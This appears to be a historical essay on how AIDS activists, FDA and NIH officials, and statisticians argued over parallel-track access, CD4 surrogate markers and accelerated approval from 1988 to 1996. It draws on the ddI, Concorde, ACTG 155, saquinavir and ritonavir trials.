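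Ellen Cooper of the FDA gave the main reason for not going further, arguing in the medical journal JAMA that releasing unproven drugs early and widely could slow or even halt controlled trials. Someone who can get a drug from a doctor has little reason to join a trial and risk getting something else. Cooper said she understood the position of a patient with a fatal disease, but she gave more weight to the many others who would benefit from the trial's results.

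Martin Delaney called it "morally offensive" to use access to treatment to force people into studies. Cooper had already considered the burden on individuals and accepted it, so this argument was unlikely to move anyone who shared her view. In 1988 Delaney tried a different one. With Fauci in attendance, he told the Infectious Diseases Society of America that restricting drugs was "itself destroying our ability to conduct clinical research". He said patients were cheating and even bribing their way into trials, taking other treatments, pooling their drugs and dropping out when they learned they were on placebo. If they could get drugs elsewhere, he argued, those who still volunteered would do so willingly and follow the rules.

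Delaney and Cooper now disagreed about a question of fact, whether open access would harm trials more by drawing away volunteers than it would help them by reducing cheating. The answer depended on how common cheating was. In the earlier example of a drug that halves deaths, secret drug-taking by 40 per cent of the placebo arm raised the number of people needed in each arm from about 200 to about 490. If open access ended the cheating, enrolment could fall by 60 per cent and the trial would still fill up on time. But if only 10 per cent were cheating, the trial would need about 240 people in each arm, and enrolment could fall by only 17 per cent without delaying it.

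Delaney relied on reports from study centres and had no measure of how often patients broke trial rules. Blood tests in the 1986 AZT trial had found the drug in few of the people on placebo, and Paul Volberding later said that tests in a much larger AZT trial also showed drug sharing to be "an incredibly small problem". The tests could not detect other forbidden medicines or show how many people had dropped out. Still, Delaney probably overstated the damage, at least to the AZT trials. His argument persuaded researchers because it concerned the quality of their data, which they already worried about, and because they could accept it without agreeing that patients had a right to the drugs.

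### From ACT UP's proposal to Fauci's speech

*Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) reconstructs the history of parallel track from interviews with the people involved. Members of the Treatment and Data Committee first presented the idea to NIAID officials and the leading ACTG investigators in April 1988, two months after sending Fauci their proposal for people too ill to join trials. Jim Eigo later defined parallel track as making a drug available, from the start of its Phase II trials, to people who could not enter those trials and had no reasonable alternative. ACT UP/New York called it the first real chance for people who could not tolerate AZT.

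Fauci at first agreed with Cooper. According to Levi, a long series of conversations with Delaney and members of ACT UP changed his mind, and he was persuaded because the parallel track would be limited to people who could not join the trial, so the trial would lose nobody. He was also worried that participants were not following trial plans, as Delaney had said. But the restriction answered Cooper's objection better than it solved Delaney's problem, because although it removed a reason to lie about eligibility, eligible people who feared the placebo still had no other way to get the drug.

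At the Montreal conference in June 1989, Fauci met the ACT UP founder Larry Kramer, who had called him "an incompetent idiot" in print. Later that month, Fauci endorsed parallel track in a speech in San Francisco. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people into trials.

Fauci had given his colleagues no warning. Levi reports that James Mason, the assistant secretary for health and Fauci's superior, was said to be angry. FDA officials had heard about the proposal and asked to discuss it, but Fauci had ignored them. The ACTG's investigators did not discuss it with him until their regular meeting the next month. Only the FDA had the legal power to release a drug, so Fauci had in effect made a promise that another agency would have to keep. Frank Young, the FDA's commissioner, responded that he had been pushing parallel track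 as hard as Fauci had. Fauci later said he had decided to announce his support and "apologize later", but never had to because everyone in Washington then "jumped on the bandwagon".

In July, Mason told Congress that the administration supported a scheme very similar to Eigo's. In August, a broad coalition of AIDS groups asked an FDA advisory committee to release drugs once researchers had found a tolerably safe dose and some preliminary evidence of benefit. The scheme would cover people who were too sick for a trial, lived too far from one, or needed a medicine not allowed in the trial.

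Most objections at this stage were about how little would be known about a drug when it was released. Robert Schooley of Massachusetts General Hospital said that Phase I studies of several AIDS drugs had missed toxic effects. William Schultz, a lawyer with the consumer group Public Citizen, supported the scheme but proposed testing it by asking whether it would have released laetrile, a supposed cancer cure with no evidence behind it. A harmless but useless drug can easily pass a safety trial, so the scheme needed to require some evidence of benefit as well. Schultz also pointed out that people with other diseases would ask for whatever the FDA did for AIDS.

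### What happened with ddI

Fauci suggested that the parallel track begin with ddI, a Bristol-Myers drug related to AZT. Early results presented in Montreal had been promising, and the company was already willing to consider early release. The FDA and Bristol-Myers wanted to supply ddI to a fairly narrow group of patients, while the activists wanted it to be available to anyone who accepted the risk. In late July they all met in New York with doctors who treated AIDS in ordinary practice, and agreed to supply the drug to people who had no other options.

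The activists then helped decide what "no other options" meant. Levi writes that they often drew on their own medical histories and were surprised when the others accommodated them. One activist wondered whether a change he had won was good policy or just suited his own needs. Levi also found that officials assumed the activists answered to an organisation, as the officials did, when most had joined the discussions through their own ability and answered to nobody in particular.

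On 28 September 1989 the government announced three ddI trials for a total of 2,600 people. It also announced two other ways to get the drug, both meant only for people who could not join a trial.

| Trial | Who could join | What they would get | How similar people could get ddI outside the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | People who had taken little or no AZT | ddI or AZT | No route |
| 117 | People who had taken AZT for a year or more | ddI or AZT | A safety study, if AZT was failing |
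| 118 | People who could not tolerate AZT | One of several doses of ddI | A treatment IND |

Open distribution filled much faster than the trials because a doctor only had to contact Bristol-Myers. By November, Jerome Groopman of New England Deaconess Hospital was warning that nobody could run a trial if everyone could choose any drug at any point. Abrams told the New York Times that early release had been "a matter of acquiescing to political pressure". Bristol-Myers replied that, according to its records, the people getting ddI outside the trials were unable to join one.

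In March 1990 Lawrence Corey, who chaired the ACTG's executive committee, said that about 400 new people a week were getting ddI openly, outside the trials, while about 45 a week were joining them, according to the Pink Sheet's *BristolMyers Dear Doctor Letter Will Warn of ddI-Associated Pancreatitis*. These figures do not show that the trials were losing anyone, since far more people may have been ineligible than eligible. Corey's remark that trial 117 was suffering most is better evidence. It was the only one of the three trials in which participants might get AZT and similar patients could get ddI openly. A doctor also had to judge whether AZT was failing, so a patient who could have joined the trial might get ddI outside it.

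Merigan later reported that recruitment to the three trials combined had dropped from between 40 and 60 people a week to 11, according to Pink Sheet. By then more than 9,000 people were taking ddI outside the trials. At 11 people a week, filling 2,600 places would take four and a half years, compared with one year at 50 a week. Merigan added that a trial of ddC, another relative of AZT, had enrolled only 3 of the 300 people it needed. Some researchers had expected this kind of harm, because people already taking one experimental drug have less reason to enter a trial of another.

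Daniel Hoth, who ran the ACTG, was not convinced. He said the ddI trials had recruited as quickly in their first six months as any AIDS trials ever had. New studies had shown that a lower dose of AZT worked as well with far fewer side effects, so more people were willing to take it. In March 1990 newspapers also reported a much higher death rate among people getting ddI openly than among trial participants, and a Harvard faculty member called it "an absolute disgrace". The FDA, the company and patients' advocates attributed most or all of the difference to how ill those people had been when they started. Doctors were also learning that ddI could inflame the pancreas. A speaker named Carter, reporting on the ddI programme in Informa's *ddI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*, suspected that open access had reduced recruitment, but said it was impossible to separate its effect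 from that of the press reports.

Fauci blamed the timing. The trials had been ready for weeks but had no ddI, while the open programme had the drug and enrolled thousands of people. "That is not a parallel track, that's a head start," he said. The government's draft rules for later drugs required trials to begin enrolling before open distribution or at the same time. Merigan thought trials should be fully enrolled before open distribution began.

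Open access probably drew some volunteers away, given the pattern Corey described, but it did not ruin the trials. The FDA approved ddI in October 1991, and by April 1992 its advisers had results from the first completed Phase II trial. Nobody can say much more about the effect of open access because, as Levi complained at the time, the officials who released the drug had set up no independent way to measure it. The recruitment figures also don't test Delaney's main prediction, that the people who still volunteered would follow the rules better, and neither side in the dispute offered data on this.

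### Rival explanations

The Lasagna committee's hearings on cancer and AIDS drugs in early 1989 show why it is hard to tell whether activists' protests or their knowledge made researchers listen. Louis Lasagna remembered a well-dressed woman dying of breast cancer who asked in moderate tones for new treatments. He also remembered about fifty AIDS activists who "came dressed in any old way", dangled their watches to show that time was running out, and seemed to have read everything he had written. Their protest may have made him pay more attention to their knowledge, and vice versa.

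Activists and friendly scientists tend to say that researchers began to listen because of the activists' knowledge. The results of the argument over trial design support this, because the activists did best where their case was sound. They won broader entry criteria and freer use of other medicines, but failed to abolish placebos. If researchers had simply been giving way to pressure, the demand to end placebos should have succeeded as well as the others, since it was also made at the FDA demonstration. But the activists also did best where statisticians already agreed with them, so they may instead have won by strengthening one side of an existing dispute.

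Some activists got into meetings with researchers before they knew the science well. Douglas Richman told Epstein that Mark Harrington's first talk to the ACTG's researchers was a lecture on cytomegalovirus, the cause of the eye infection that was blinding people with AIDS. Richman said it was so inaccurate that he "would have punished a medical student for" it. Harrington later became, in Richman's words, a "very sophisticated important contributor". Eigo, too, had met the head of New York University's AIDS trials unit only three months after joining ACT UP. Learning the science probably helped the activists stay in these meetings more than it helped them get in.

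The threat of protest better explains how activists gained access, and some researchers admitted that it influenced them. In August 1989 the ACTG stopped a trial of AZT in people without symptoms after the drug appeared to delay AIDS. Martin Hirsch, a member of its executive committee, later said that researchers would have been "strung up on trees" if they had kept the result quiet, and even sooner if they had announced it and kept the placebo group. Researchers running a similar trial in Britain, Ireland and France judged that the American result left the question open, and they continued. They faced much less activism, but the epidemic there was also smaller, and Susan Ellenberg thought the British were generally more sceptical about treatments.

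Protest also helped the activists win seats on the ACTG's committees. Fauci granted the seats after a year-long campaign that included a large demonstration at NIH in May 1990. The investigators had resisted. According to the journalist Bruce Nussbaum, one of them asked Hoth what would happen to a serious scientific discussion if someone in the room thought peptide T, an unproven drug, was "the greatest thing since sliced bread". Once on the committees, the activists needed more than protest. They had to give useful advice, such as which entry criterion to drop.

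Activists were useful to researchers partly because they understood accrual, the enrollment of patients in trials. Fauci said the activists had "an extraordinary instinct" for what would work in the community, and probably a better feel for a workable trial than the investigators had. Activists could also affect recruitment. Project Inform held town meetings and published its opinions of experimental drugs, which in effect encouraged patients to stay in a trial or leave it. In New York, the AIDS Treatment Registry published a booklet by Rebecca Smith that listed questions to ask before joining a trial. Even without a boycott threat, researchers could see that a trial activists disliked might not enroll enough patients.

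This gave them power over the ACTG, which was short of participants. It does less to explain why the FDA changed, because the FDA did not run trials or have to recruit for them. The activists' influence was also greatest among white gay men, who were already joining trials. They had much less to offer researchers trying to recruit drug users or Black women.

Deregulation explains much of what changed at the FDA. Nichols notes that the agency had proposed very broad access to experimental drugs for people with serious diseases in June 1983, almost four years before ACT UP existed. The rules announced in October 1988, which allowed approval after Phase II, came partly at the urging of a deregulation task force chaired by Vice President George Bush. They applied to Parkinson's disease and some cancers as well as AIDS. As commissioner, Young had tried to reduce regulation and speed up reviews.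 In July 1988 he stunned many researchers by letting patients import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs, saying he would not be the commissioner who "robs them of hope". The activists pushed in the same direction and may have hastened these changes. But people who wanted lighter regulation had no particular reason to care whether a trial admitted patients who tested negative for p24.

Sympathetic officials and Bristol-Myers also had their own motives for supporting parallel track. Levi describes "a bidding war for community support" between Fauci and Young. Fauci was under harsh personal attack from activists, though Levi thought he also sincerely supported the idea. Young was in trouble with Congress, and one activist described him as "tired of being out-Fauci-ed". Bristol-Myers gained goodwill, a chance to tell most of the country's AIDS doctors about its drug before approval, and probably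 a friendlier hearing at the FDA. Parallel track needed all three, and Eigo's proposal could easily have failed with a less ambitious commissioner or a more reluctant company.

The last explanation is the activists' own backgrounds. Epstein points out that the leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, like most of the scientists they talked to, and that they could turn these advantages into scientific credibility. Some also had political experience. Eigo told the ACT UP Oral History Project that he had protested against the Vietnam War while at school and had later trained for a sit-in at a senator's office. Maxine Wolfe of ACT UP's Women's Caucus said that the men were routinely meeting NIAID officials, while the women had to occupy Hoth's office just to get a meeting. This is one participant's account, and the women were also asking for different things, but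 it suggests that the ability to raise an argument in a meeting depended on more than the argument's quality.

The effect of the activists' education is especially hard to separate from the effect of their knowledge, because education made the science easier to learn and also made the activists seem more familiar to professors. Lein's experience suggests that manner and appearance didn't decide everything, since researchers who had dismissed her on sight changed their minds when she talked.

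The changes need more than one explanation. Deregulation and rivalry among officials best explain the wider access to drugs, and protest best explains the activists' presence on committees. Their knowledge mattered most in the arguments over trial design, where they had allies among the statisticians and could tell researchers what patients would accept. Parallel track depended on several of these factors, but it also required a proposal narrow enough for Fauci to defend, which protest alone could not have produced.

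### What evidence would separate them

Dated documents would help more than further recollections. Comparing successive drafts of trial plans with the minutes of ACTG meetings could show whether researchers changed a rule after a demonstration, after a meeting with activists, or after a trial had failed to recruit. If recruitment was the main influence, the trials that were recruiting most slowly should have changed first. If the activists' arguments were the main influence, changes should have followed the points they raised, even in trials that were recruiting well.

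Historians could also compare AIDS with other diseases. Cancer patients lived under the same FDA and the same deregulating administration but had no equivalent of ACT UP in 1989. Changes that reached both cancer and AIDS drugs were therefore probably due more to the administration, while those confined to AIDS drugs were probably due more to the activists or to unusual features of the epidemic. Historians could test the effect of class and education, an issue raised by Wolfe's complaint, by comparing how officials answered similar requests from different groups of AIDS activists.

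Most of the existing evidence comes from interviews with activists who succeeded and officials who backed them. Both groups have reasons to credit persuasion rather than pressure, since persuasion makes the activists look clever and the officials open-minded, while pressure makes the officials look weak. Levi spoke to people within about two years of the events, and Epstein quotes interviews from 1993 and 1994, when the participants knew how things had turned out. Abrams's remark about political pressure is valuable because he made it in November 1989, while the ddI programme was under way, and because it flattered no one, including Abrams.

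Activists and Cooper gave different accounts of the New York meeting on ddI. Many activists told Levi that the meeting had been a breakthrough with Cooper, and that she had become more flexible after hearing from doctors in ordinary practice. Cooper said that she had always been open to advice and that the activists had become less confrontational.

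## Surrogate markers and the activists' change of mind, 1989 to 1996

Parallel track let thousands of people take ddI before the FDA approved it, but only because Bristol-Myers was willing to give the drug away. Once the FDA approved a drug, its maker could sell it and insurers would usually pay. In 1990, approval of ddI and its relative ddC still looked years away, because the FDA wanted trials that counted deaths and new opportunistic infections. John James of AIDS Treatment News called these "dinosaur trials".

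The activists wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, or laboratory measure, instead. The agency already approved heart drugs because they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, and cancer specialists sometimes judged a drug by whether tumours shrank. For HIV the obvious candidate was the CD4 count.

### How much time a marker saves

A European trial of AZT called Concorde gives an idea of the time saved, because its researchers recorded both illness and CD4 counts. They planned to follow 2,000 people without symptoms for three years, according to the trial's formal report, *Concorde* (Aboulker, Babiker and colleagues, 1994). They expected 15 per cent to fall ill in that time without early treatment, and wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a cut to 10 per cent. CD4 counts differed after only three months, when people who had started AZT had gained a median of 20 cells and the others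 had lost 9.

The published figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 140 cells. A trial needs about 370 people in each group to detect a difference of 29 cells, by the formula 16 × (σ/δ)².

| | Trial that counts illnesses | Trial that compares CD4 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference to detect | 15% v 10% | 29 cells |
| People needed | 2,000 | about 740 |
| Follow-up for each person | 3 years | 3 months |

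Concorde enrolled about 47 people a month. At that rate, the CD4 trial would have taken about a year and a half, while Concorde took more than four years.

### How a drug can raise the count without prolonging life

In September 1989 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, held a workshop on markers for HIV drugs that ended without agreement. Anthony Fauci favoured the CD4 count. He said that other laboratory readings rose as people got sicker but nobody died of those, whereas "nobody can make it without CD4 cells". Martin Delaney found the CD4 count "intuitively correct" as a marker.

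Some of the objections were practical. A person's count varies with the time of day, the previous night's sleep and the laboratory that does the test, though a large randomised trial can cope with this variation. Susan Ellenberg raised a harder problem. Everyone agreed that people with low counts were likely to get sick sooner, but this doesn't show that a drug which raises the count will change the course of the disease. Aspirin, similarly, can bring down a fever caused by a dangerous infection without curing the infection.

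A surrogate marker had just misled heart specialists. James Bilstad, an FDA official, described drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats, the accepted marker, but tripled the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest.

An HIV drug could raise a patient's CD4 count without improving their health. It might move CD4 cells into the blood from elsewhere in the body, so a blood test would count more of them even though the body had no more than before. The rise might be too small to prevent infections, or it might end too soon because resistant virus takes over. The drug might also do harm that doesn't affect the count, as AZT did when it damaged bone marrow.

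In February 1991, Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician who had analyzed data from the 1986 AZT trial, told an FDA advisory committee that patients whose counts rose on AZT had done better than those whose counts did not. This supported the activists, though less strongly than it seems to. The trial had assigned AZT at random, but this comparison was not randomized, and those whose counts rose may have had healthier immune systems to begin with. Tsiatis also found that AZT had helped patients more than the rise in their counts could explain, so a marker could understate a drug's benefit as well as overstate it.

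Delaney thought CD4 counts were good enough because they predicted a good part of a treatment's benefit. Project Inform compared the demand for proof to asking about "the scientific nature of combustion" while the house burns. The comparison assumes that the treatments were already known to work.

### AZT for people without symptoms

The trial that the ACTG stopped in August 1989, known as ACTG 019, tested AZT in people who had HIV and fewer than 500 CD4 cells but no symptoms. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990), the trial's report, gives the results after an average of 55 weeks:

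| | Placebo | AZT, 500 mg a day | AZT, 1,500 mg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 428 | 453 | 457 |
| Developed AIDS | 33 (7.7%) | 11 (2.4%) | 14 (3.1%) |

The low dose cut the risk of AIDS by about two thirds, or 5.3 percentage points. Of every 100 people who took it for about a year, 5 avoided an AIDS diagnosis, 2 developed AIDS anyway, and 92 would have stayed free of it even without the drug. Doctors had to treat about 19 people to prevent one diagnosis that year.

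A second trial, ACTG 016, had ended a few weeks earlier with a similar result in people with mild symptoms. *The safety and efficacy of zidovudine (AZT) in the treatment of subjects* (Fischl, Richman and colleagues, 1990) later described it in full. Of the trial's 713 participants, 36 on placebo and 14 on AZT had progressed to AIDS.

Ellen Cooper of the FDA doubted that a benefit to so few people justified giving a toxic drug to so many. But about 600,000 Americans had HIV and fewer than 500 CD4 cells but not yet AIDS. If the result applied to all of them, AZT would prevent about 32,000 AIDS diagnoses in a year. Whether that was worth the side effects depended largely on how long the delay lasted, which a 55-week trial could not show. Paul Volberding and his co-authors warned that the groups' results might end up alike once the virus became resistant, and that AZT might delay AIDS without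 lengthening life.

In March 1990, a month before the report appeared, the FDA extended AZT's approval to everyone with HIV whose count was below 500. This increased the drug's potential market more than tenfold. Project Inform's newsletter suggested that the only question left was whether people with higher counts should take it too. In Britain, the immunologist Anthony Pinching listed fifteen questions about early treatment that the trial had left unanswered.

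### Concorde

Concorde's researchers had enrolled people in Britain, Ireland and France from October 1988. They randomly assigned them to start AZT at once or to take a placebo and start AZT later, originally when they became ill. After ACTG 019 ended, doctors could also give AZT to participants in the deferred group whose CD4 counts stayed below 500. The researchers announced their first results in April 1993 and published the full report a year later. It gives these figures:

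| | AZT at once | AZT deferred |
|---|---|---|
| People | 877 | 872 |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Median change in CD4 count at three months | +20 | −9 |

Chance could easily explain the small difference in survival, but not the difference in CD4 counts. People who started AZT early had counts about 30 cells higher for at least three years, with no measurable benefit. Aboulker and colleagues wrote that the researchers might have stopped the trial early with "a false-positive result" if they had judged AZT by how long CD4 counts took to fall to a set level.

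The two trials disagreed much less than the headlines suggested. Aboulker and colleagues reanalysed their own data using ACTG 019's entry criteria, similar endpoints and a cut-off of 55 weeks. By then 24 of 505 people on immediate AZT (4.8 per cent) had become seriously ill or died, compared with 37 of 509 in the deferred group (7.3 per cent). This advantage was similar to the American result but weaker, and it disappeared over the whole trial.

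Resistance is the most likely reason. *When to start antiretroviral treatment* attributes the result to it, because people who started early were more likely to carry resistant virus by the time they fell ill, when they needed the drug most. AZT alone helped each person for a limited period, and starting early meant using up that period early. ACTG 019 had ended while its participants were still benefiting.

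American researchers and activists had two serious objections. First, Concorde's participants took a gram of AZT a day, twice what had become the usual dose. Second, many people in the deferred group had taken AZT too. Concorde's researchers still analysed everyone in the group they had been randomly assigned to, a rule called intention to treat. As with secret drug-taking in a placebo trial, AZT use in the deferred group could have hidden a real benefit. Aboulker and colleagues replied that the groups had been treated very differently. Before they fell ill, people in the immediate group had spent 81 per cent of their time on AZT, against 16 per cent in the deferred group. The manufacturer was not persuaded, and its representatives on the trial's committee refused to endorse the report.

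An American trial later weakened both objections. *A comparison of immediate with deferred zidovudine therapy for asymptomatic HIV-infected adults* (1995) followed 1,637 people with 500 or more CD4 cells at entry for up to six and a half years. One group took the usual 500 mg a day from the start. Their CD4 counts fell more slowly than the deferred group's, but there was no significant difference in deaths, with 47 in the immediate group and 51 in the deferred group. A trial in veterans with early symptoms, *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* (1992), had already found that early AZT delayed AIDS without improving survival.

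John James proposed another way to defend the CD4 count as a surrogate marker. He wanted researchers to check whether the individuals whose counts rose had done better, rather than compare the groups' typical counts. His proposal was the same as Tsiatis's method and had the same weakness.

### ddI, ddC and accelerated approval

By the time the Concorde results came out, the FDA had already approved two drugs based on CD4 counts. San Francisco activists had proposed conditional approval, under which a company could sell a drug on the basis of marker evidence while it ran further trials, and the FDA would withdraw the drug if those trials failed. Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness, which wanted less regulation of business, supported the plan. New York activists were less enthusiastic. David Barr worried that a badly run scheme would make it impossible to collect good data.

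At the February 1991 meeting where Tsiatis spoke, Delaney argued that long survival trials were becoming impractical, whatever their merits. Patients would not stay in a trial of one drug for two or three years while newer ones appeared. He had a point, although Project Inform's own bulletins were part of the reason patients would not stay. The committee voted unanimously to accept CD4 counts as evidence for drugs of AZT's type. Barr told the medical journal JAMA that they might discover a year later that the decision was a mistake, but "the choice on the other side is no treatment". Cooper, who had resigned from her post two months earlier, was watching from the audience. She warned Delaney that he could do himself "more harm than good".

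The committee considered ddI in July. On the second day it looked at early data from trial 117, which compared ddI with AZT in people already taking AZT. CD4 counts were falling in those still on AZT and rising modestly in those who had switched. The committee recommended approval by five votes to two.

Deborah Cotton of Harvard Medical School voted against approval. She thought the decision would encourage other companies to apply with inadequate data. She also thought it would be hard to explain to participants in the unfinished trials why they should risk getting AZT when a doctor could now prescribe ddI. Paul Meier, a Chicago statistician, voted for approval but feared the committee was "ratcheting down" the FDA's standards.

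Cotton's second fear did not come true. By April 1992 researchers had completed one of the ddI trials, and people on ddI had done better clinically, as their CD4 counts had predicted. The committee then considered ddC with more confidence.

The evidence for ddC was much thinner. ACTG 106, a trial designed to find a safe dose, had tested it with AZT in 56 people, split among six dosing plans with no comparison group. But CD4 counts rose by an average of about 120 cells in the people on higher doses, far more than anyone had seen in patients so ill. Chemists working in basements began making ddC for the buyers' clubs. Derek Hodel, who ran a New York club, estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking it by late 1991. Many doctors encouraged them. A much larger trial, ACTG 155, was already under way, but its results were more than a year away.

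A week before the April meeting, the FDA's new commissioner, David Kessler, had formally adopted the activists' scheme. He called it accelerated rather than conditional approval because insurers might refuse to pay for a drug that was only conditionally approved. The committee recommended ddC for use with AZT by eight votes to three, and the FDA approved it in June. Cotton again voted no, and told the journal Science that the committee had had to "pound" the data "into a scientific conclusion". She argued that if doctors were soon prescribing many drugs in many combinations, nobody could tell which ones worked. Kessler replied that if later trials went badly, the FDA would put "the genie back in the bottle".

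Margaret Fischl presented the results of ACTG 155 in Berlin in June 1993. Forty-two per cent of the people on AZT had become seriously ill or died, compared with 43 per cent of those on ddC and 39 per cent of those on both. The differences were not statistically significant, but the combination had raised CD4 counts more than either drug alone, as in the small trial.

Fischl stressed that the combination seemed to help people who started with 150 to 300 CD4 cells. Barr and other activists objected from the floor that she was searching for good news. Fischl's team replied that they had chosen the subgroups before looking at the results. Choosing them in advance answers part of the objection, but if a drug does nothing and researchers test three separate subgroups, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect. Mark Harrington added that Fischl's favoured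 subgroup had the fewest illnesses and deaths, which made its result the least reliable. Ellenberg praised the activists for becoming "very methodologically astute".

Hoffmann-La Roche, which made ddC, had promised further trials as a condition of approval. It never carried them out, according to Treatment Action Group's *Access versus Answers*, which Harrington wrote in 1996. The FDA left ddC on the market.

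### The dispute over saquinavir

By then Harrington, Barr and several other New Yorkers had formed the Treatment Action Group, or TAG. That December, in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, Harrington blamed new problems on some of the activists' victories, including accelerated approval. He also complained that the people designing new trials were "proceeding as though nothing was wrong" after Concorde and ACTG 155.

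The first test of this new attitude was saquinavir, a Roche drug. Unlike AZT, it was a protease inhibitor, which blocks an enzyme HIV needs to assemble working copies of itself. Roche had tested it for 24 weeks in 302 people, only 99 of whom took the combination it wanted to sell, saquinavir with AZT and ddC. POZ's *Protease Inhibited* reports moderate falls in the amount of virus and CD4 gains of 25 to 50 cells. The lower figure is smaller than the CD4 gap that had made no difference in Concorde. In his *POZ Insider* column, the journalist Mike Barr (1994) pointed out that Roche had not even established the best dose. The highest dose tested so far had caused no significant side effects, so a larger one might well have worked better.

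On 16 June 1994, eight activists wrote to Kessler asking him not to invite an application yet. Treatment Action Group's *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2012) lists Harrington, David Barr, Hodel and 26-year-old Spencer Cox among them. Besides the weak data, they raised an objection that had not come up with ddI. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* argues that once saquinavir was approved, researchers would feel ethically bound to compare every later protease inhibitor with it. If nobody knew whether saquinavir worked, matching it would not show that a new drug worked. ACT UP's 1989 proposal to test new drugs against each other had the same weakness.

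They proposed a "large simple trial" instead. It would randomly assign people with fewer than 500 CD4 cells to a placebo or one of two doses of saquinavir, and let everyone take whatever other HIV drugs they liked. People who had run out of treatments, or had fewer than 50 CD4 cells, could get saquinavir outside the trial. TAG first estimated that the trial would need 18,000 participants, and Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported that it would last two to five years.

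The trial had to be so large because TAG wanted to detect moderate benefits. Peter Staley, who had co-founded TAG, explained in POZ that earlier trials had looked only for "home runs" and would have missed any "singles or doubles". Suppose, for example, that 20 per cent of people on existing drugs would develop AIDS or die during a trial. With 200 people in each arm, researchers can reliably detect a drug that halves that rate. If 18,000 people are divided among three arms and two bands of CD4 count, each group has 3,000 people, enough to detect a fall from 20 to about 17 per cent. Several drugs with effects of that size might add up to a good treatment, but trials of a few hundred people could not reliably detect those effects.

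Other activists were appalled. Project Inform circulated a statement defending accelerated approval and got groups around the country to endorse it. Critics often complained that the placebo was unethical and that nobody would enrol. Staley agreed that a traditional placebo would be unethical, but said nobody in this trial would have to give up other treatment. Brenda Lein of Project Inform thought the New Yorkers had lost touch with patients. She answered hotline calls from people who wanted the drug, and said TAG had no such constituency.

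Staley reversed this argument, writing that early approval mostly helped people like himself, gay white men with expert doctors and subscriptions to the newsletters. In the public clinics of New York, Newark and Miami, he said, patients got AZT until they could no longer tolerate it or died, because doctors there did not bother with unproven drugs. This is a strong point about who benefits from approval, but it's less clear that a trial showing a modest benefit would have changed what an overstretched clinic prescribed.

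The letter may have had little effect on saquinavir, since the FDA told TAG it had already informed Roche that an application was premature. But it startled officials. Kessler (1994) opened his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* in November by describing the activists' "extraordinary plea" to him to hold back on approving HIV drugs. More than forty activist groups had testified at an FDA meeting that September. Some, from the Midwest and the South, said that groups on the East and West Coasts did not speak for them.

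TAG set conditions for accelerated approval but did not ask the FDA to abolish it. Harrington (1995) restated those conditions a year later in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir*. Trials capable of showing a clinical benefit had to be well under way, there had to be good evidence from both CD4 counts and viral load, the drug had to be acceptably safe, and the company had to supply it to people outside the trials. The activist groups agreed on the last condition. Even before the quarrel had fully died down, TAG, Project Inform and ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee signed a joint petition for wider access to the drug, which POZ took as a sign of a truce.

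The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval at the end of 1995, much too soon for an 18,000-person trial to have produced an answer.

### Spencer Cox and the ritonavir trial

The proposal had more influence on ritonavir, a protease inhibitor made by Abbott. In 1995 Cox designed a trial in which participants took any of the available AZT-like drugs, alone or together, and were randomly assigned to add either ritonavir or a placebo. Cox had studied theatre and literature and had come to New York hoping to act and write plays. According to his obituary in The Independent, he learned soon after arriving that he had HIV.

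Abbott's trial enrolled 1,090 people with AIDS. About six months in, 8.4 per cent of those on placebo had died, compared with 4.8 per cent of those on ritonavir. The drug had prevented about one death for every 28 people who took it. Cox saw the survival curves in a packed conference hall in Washington in January 1996 and started crying. Within weeks the FDA gave ritonavir full approval instead of accelerated approval, because the company had shown that the drug reduced deaths.

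After Cox's death in 2012, his colleagues wrote in Treatment Action Group's *Patrick Spencer Cox* (2012) that he "created the study design" and that researchers have used it as a model ever since. The film-maker David France was more careful in Gay City News' *Spencer Cox's Legacy as a Treatment Activist and a Gay Man*, saying that Cox had written the design up but that it was "not his exclusive thinking", and that he had borrowed from trials of heart drugs. France's account is more likely to be right, because cancer researchers had long added new drugs to patients' usual treatment, and TAG had proposed the same arrangement for saquinavir. Both tributes also come from friends. Even so, Cox, a former theatre student, had taken a sound design from other fields and helped to get a drug company to use it.

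The ritonavir trial let participants take other medicines, as ACT UP had demanded in 1989, but it also used a placebo, which ACT UP had wanted to abolish. Its results suggested that researchers did not always have to choose between quick marker trials and slow survival trials. The trial was both quick and conclusive because its participants were very sick and the drug was powerful. In people as healthy as the participants in Concorde, even a powerful drug would have taken years to show an effect on deaths.

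### Learning or absorption

G'dali Braverman, of ACT UP's second San Francisco chapter, thought activists like those in TAG had lost sight of people who needed a drug immediately and had begun "to think like a scientist". Garance Franke-Ruta, who had joined ACT UP at 17 and moved to TAG, partly agreed. She said that knowing more about what was possible had limited "what it is that you're willing to ask for".

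The timing suggests that TAG's members were learning from evidence. They turned against early approval after Concorde, after ACTG 155 and after Roche had failed to do its follow-up trials. They did not simply adopt the opinions of the researchers they worked with, since they contradicted both the American officials who had responded to Concorde by telling doctors to change nothing and Fischl, who was still defending the combination. They sided with the statisticians, who had taught them much of what they knew about trials, so if anyone had co-opted them, it was Ellenberg and Byar. Barr had been uneasy about conditional approval in 1991, before any of the bad results, so the evidence strengthened a doubt that some New Yorkers already had.

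But the San Francisco activists had read the same papers and knew much the same science, and most of them did not change their minds. Part of the disagreement was about values. A person likely to die within a year has good reason to want an unproven drug, while someone who expects to live for ten years gains more from a trial that shows which drugs work. No statistical method can determine how to weigh these interests against each other. Many of TAG's members had HIV, so they were giving up their own chances as well as other people's. Some had also lost hope of being saved. Moisés Agosto of TAG said activists had joined in the 1980s to save their own lives, and that he no longer expected to save his. Someone who has concluded that the available drugs are poor has less to lose by waiting for proof.

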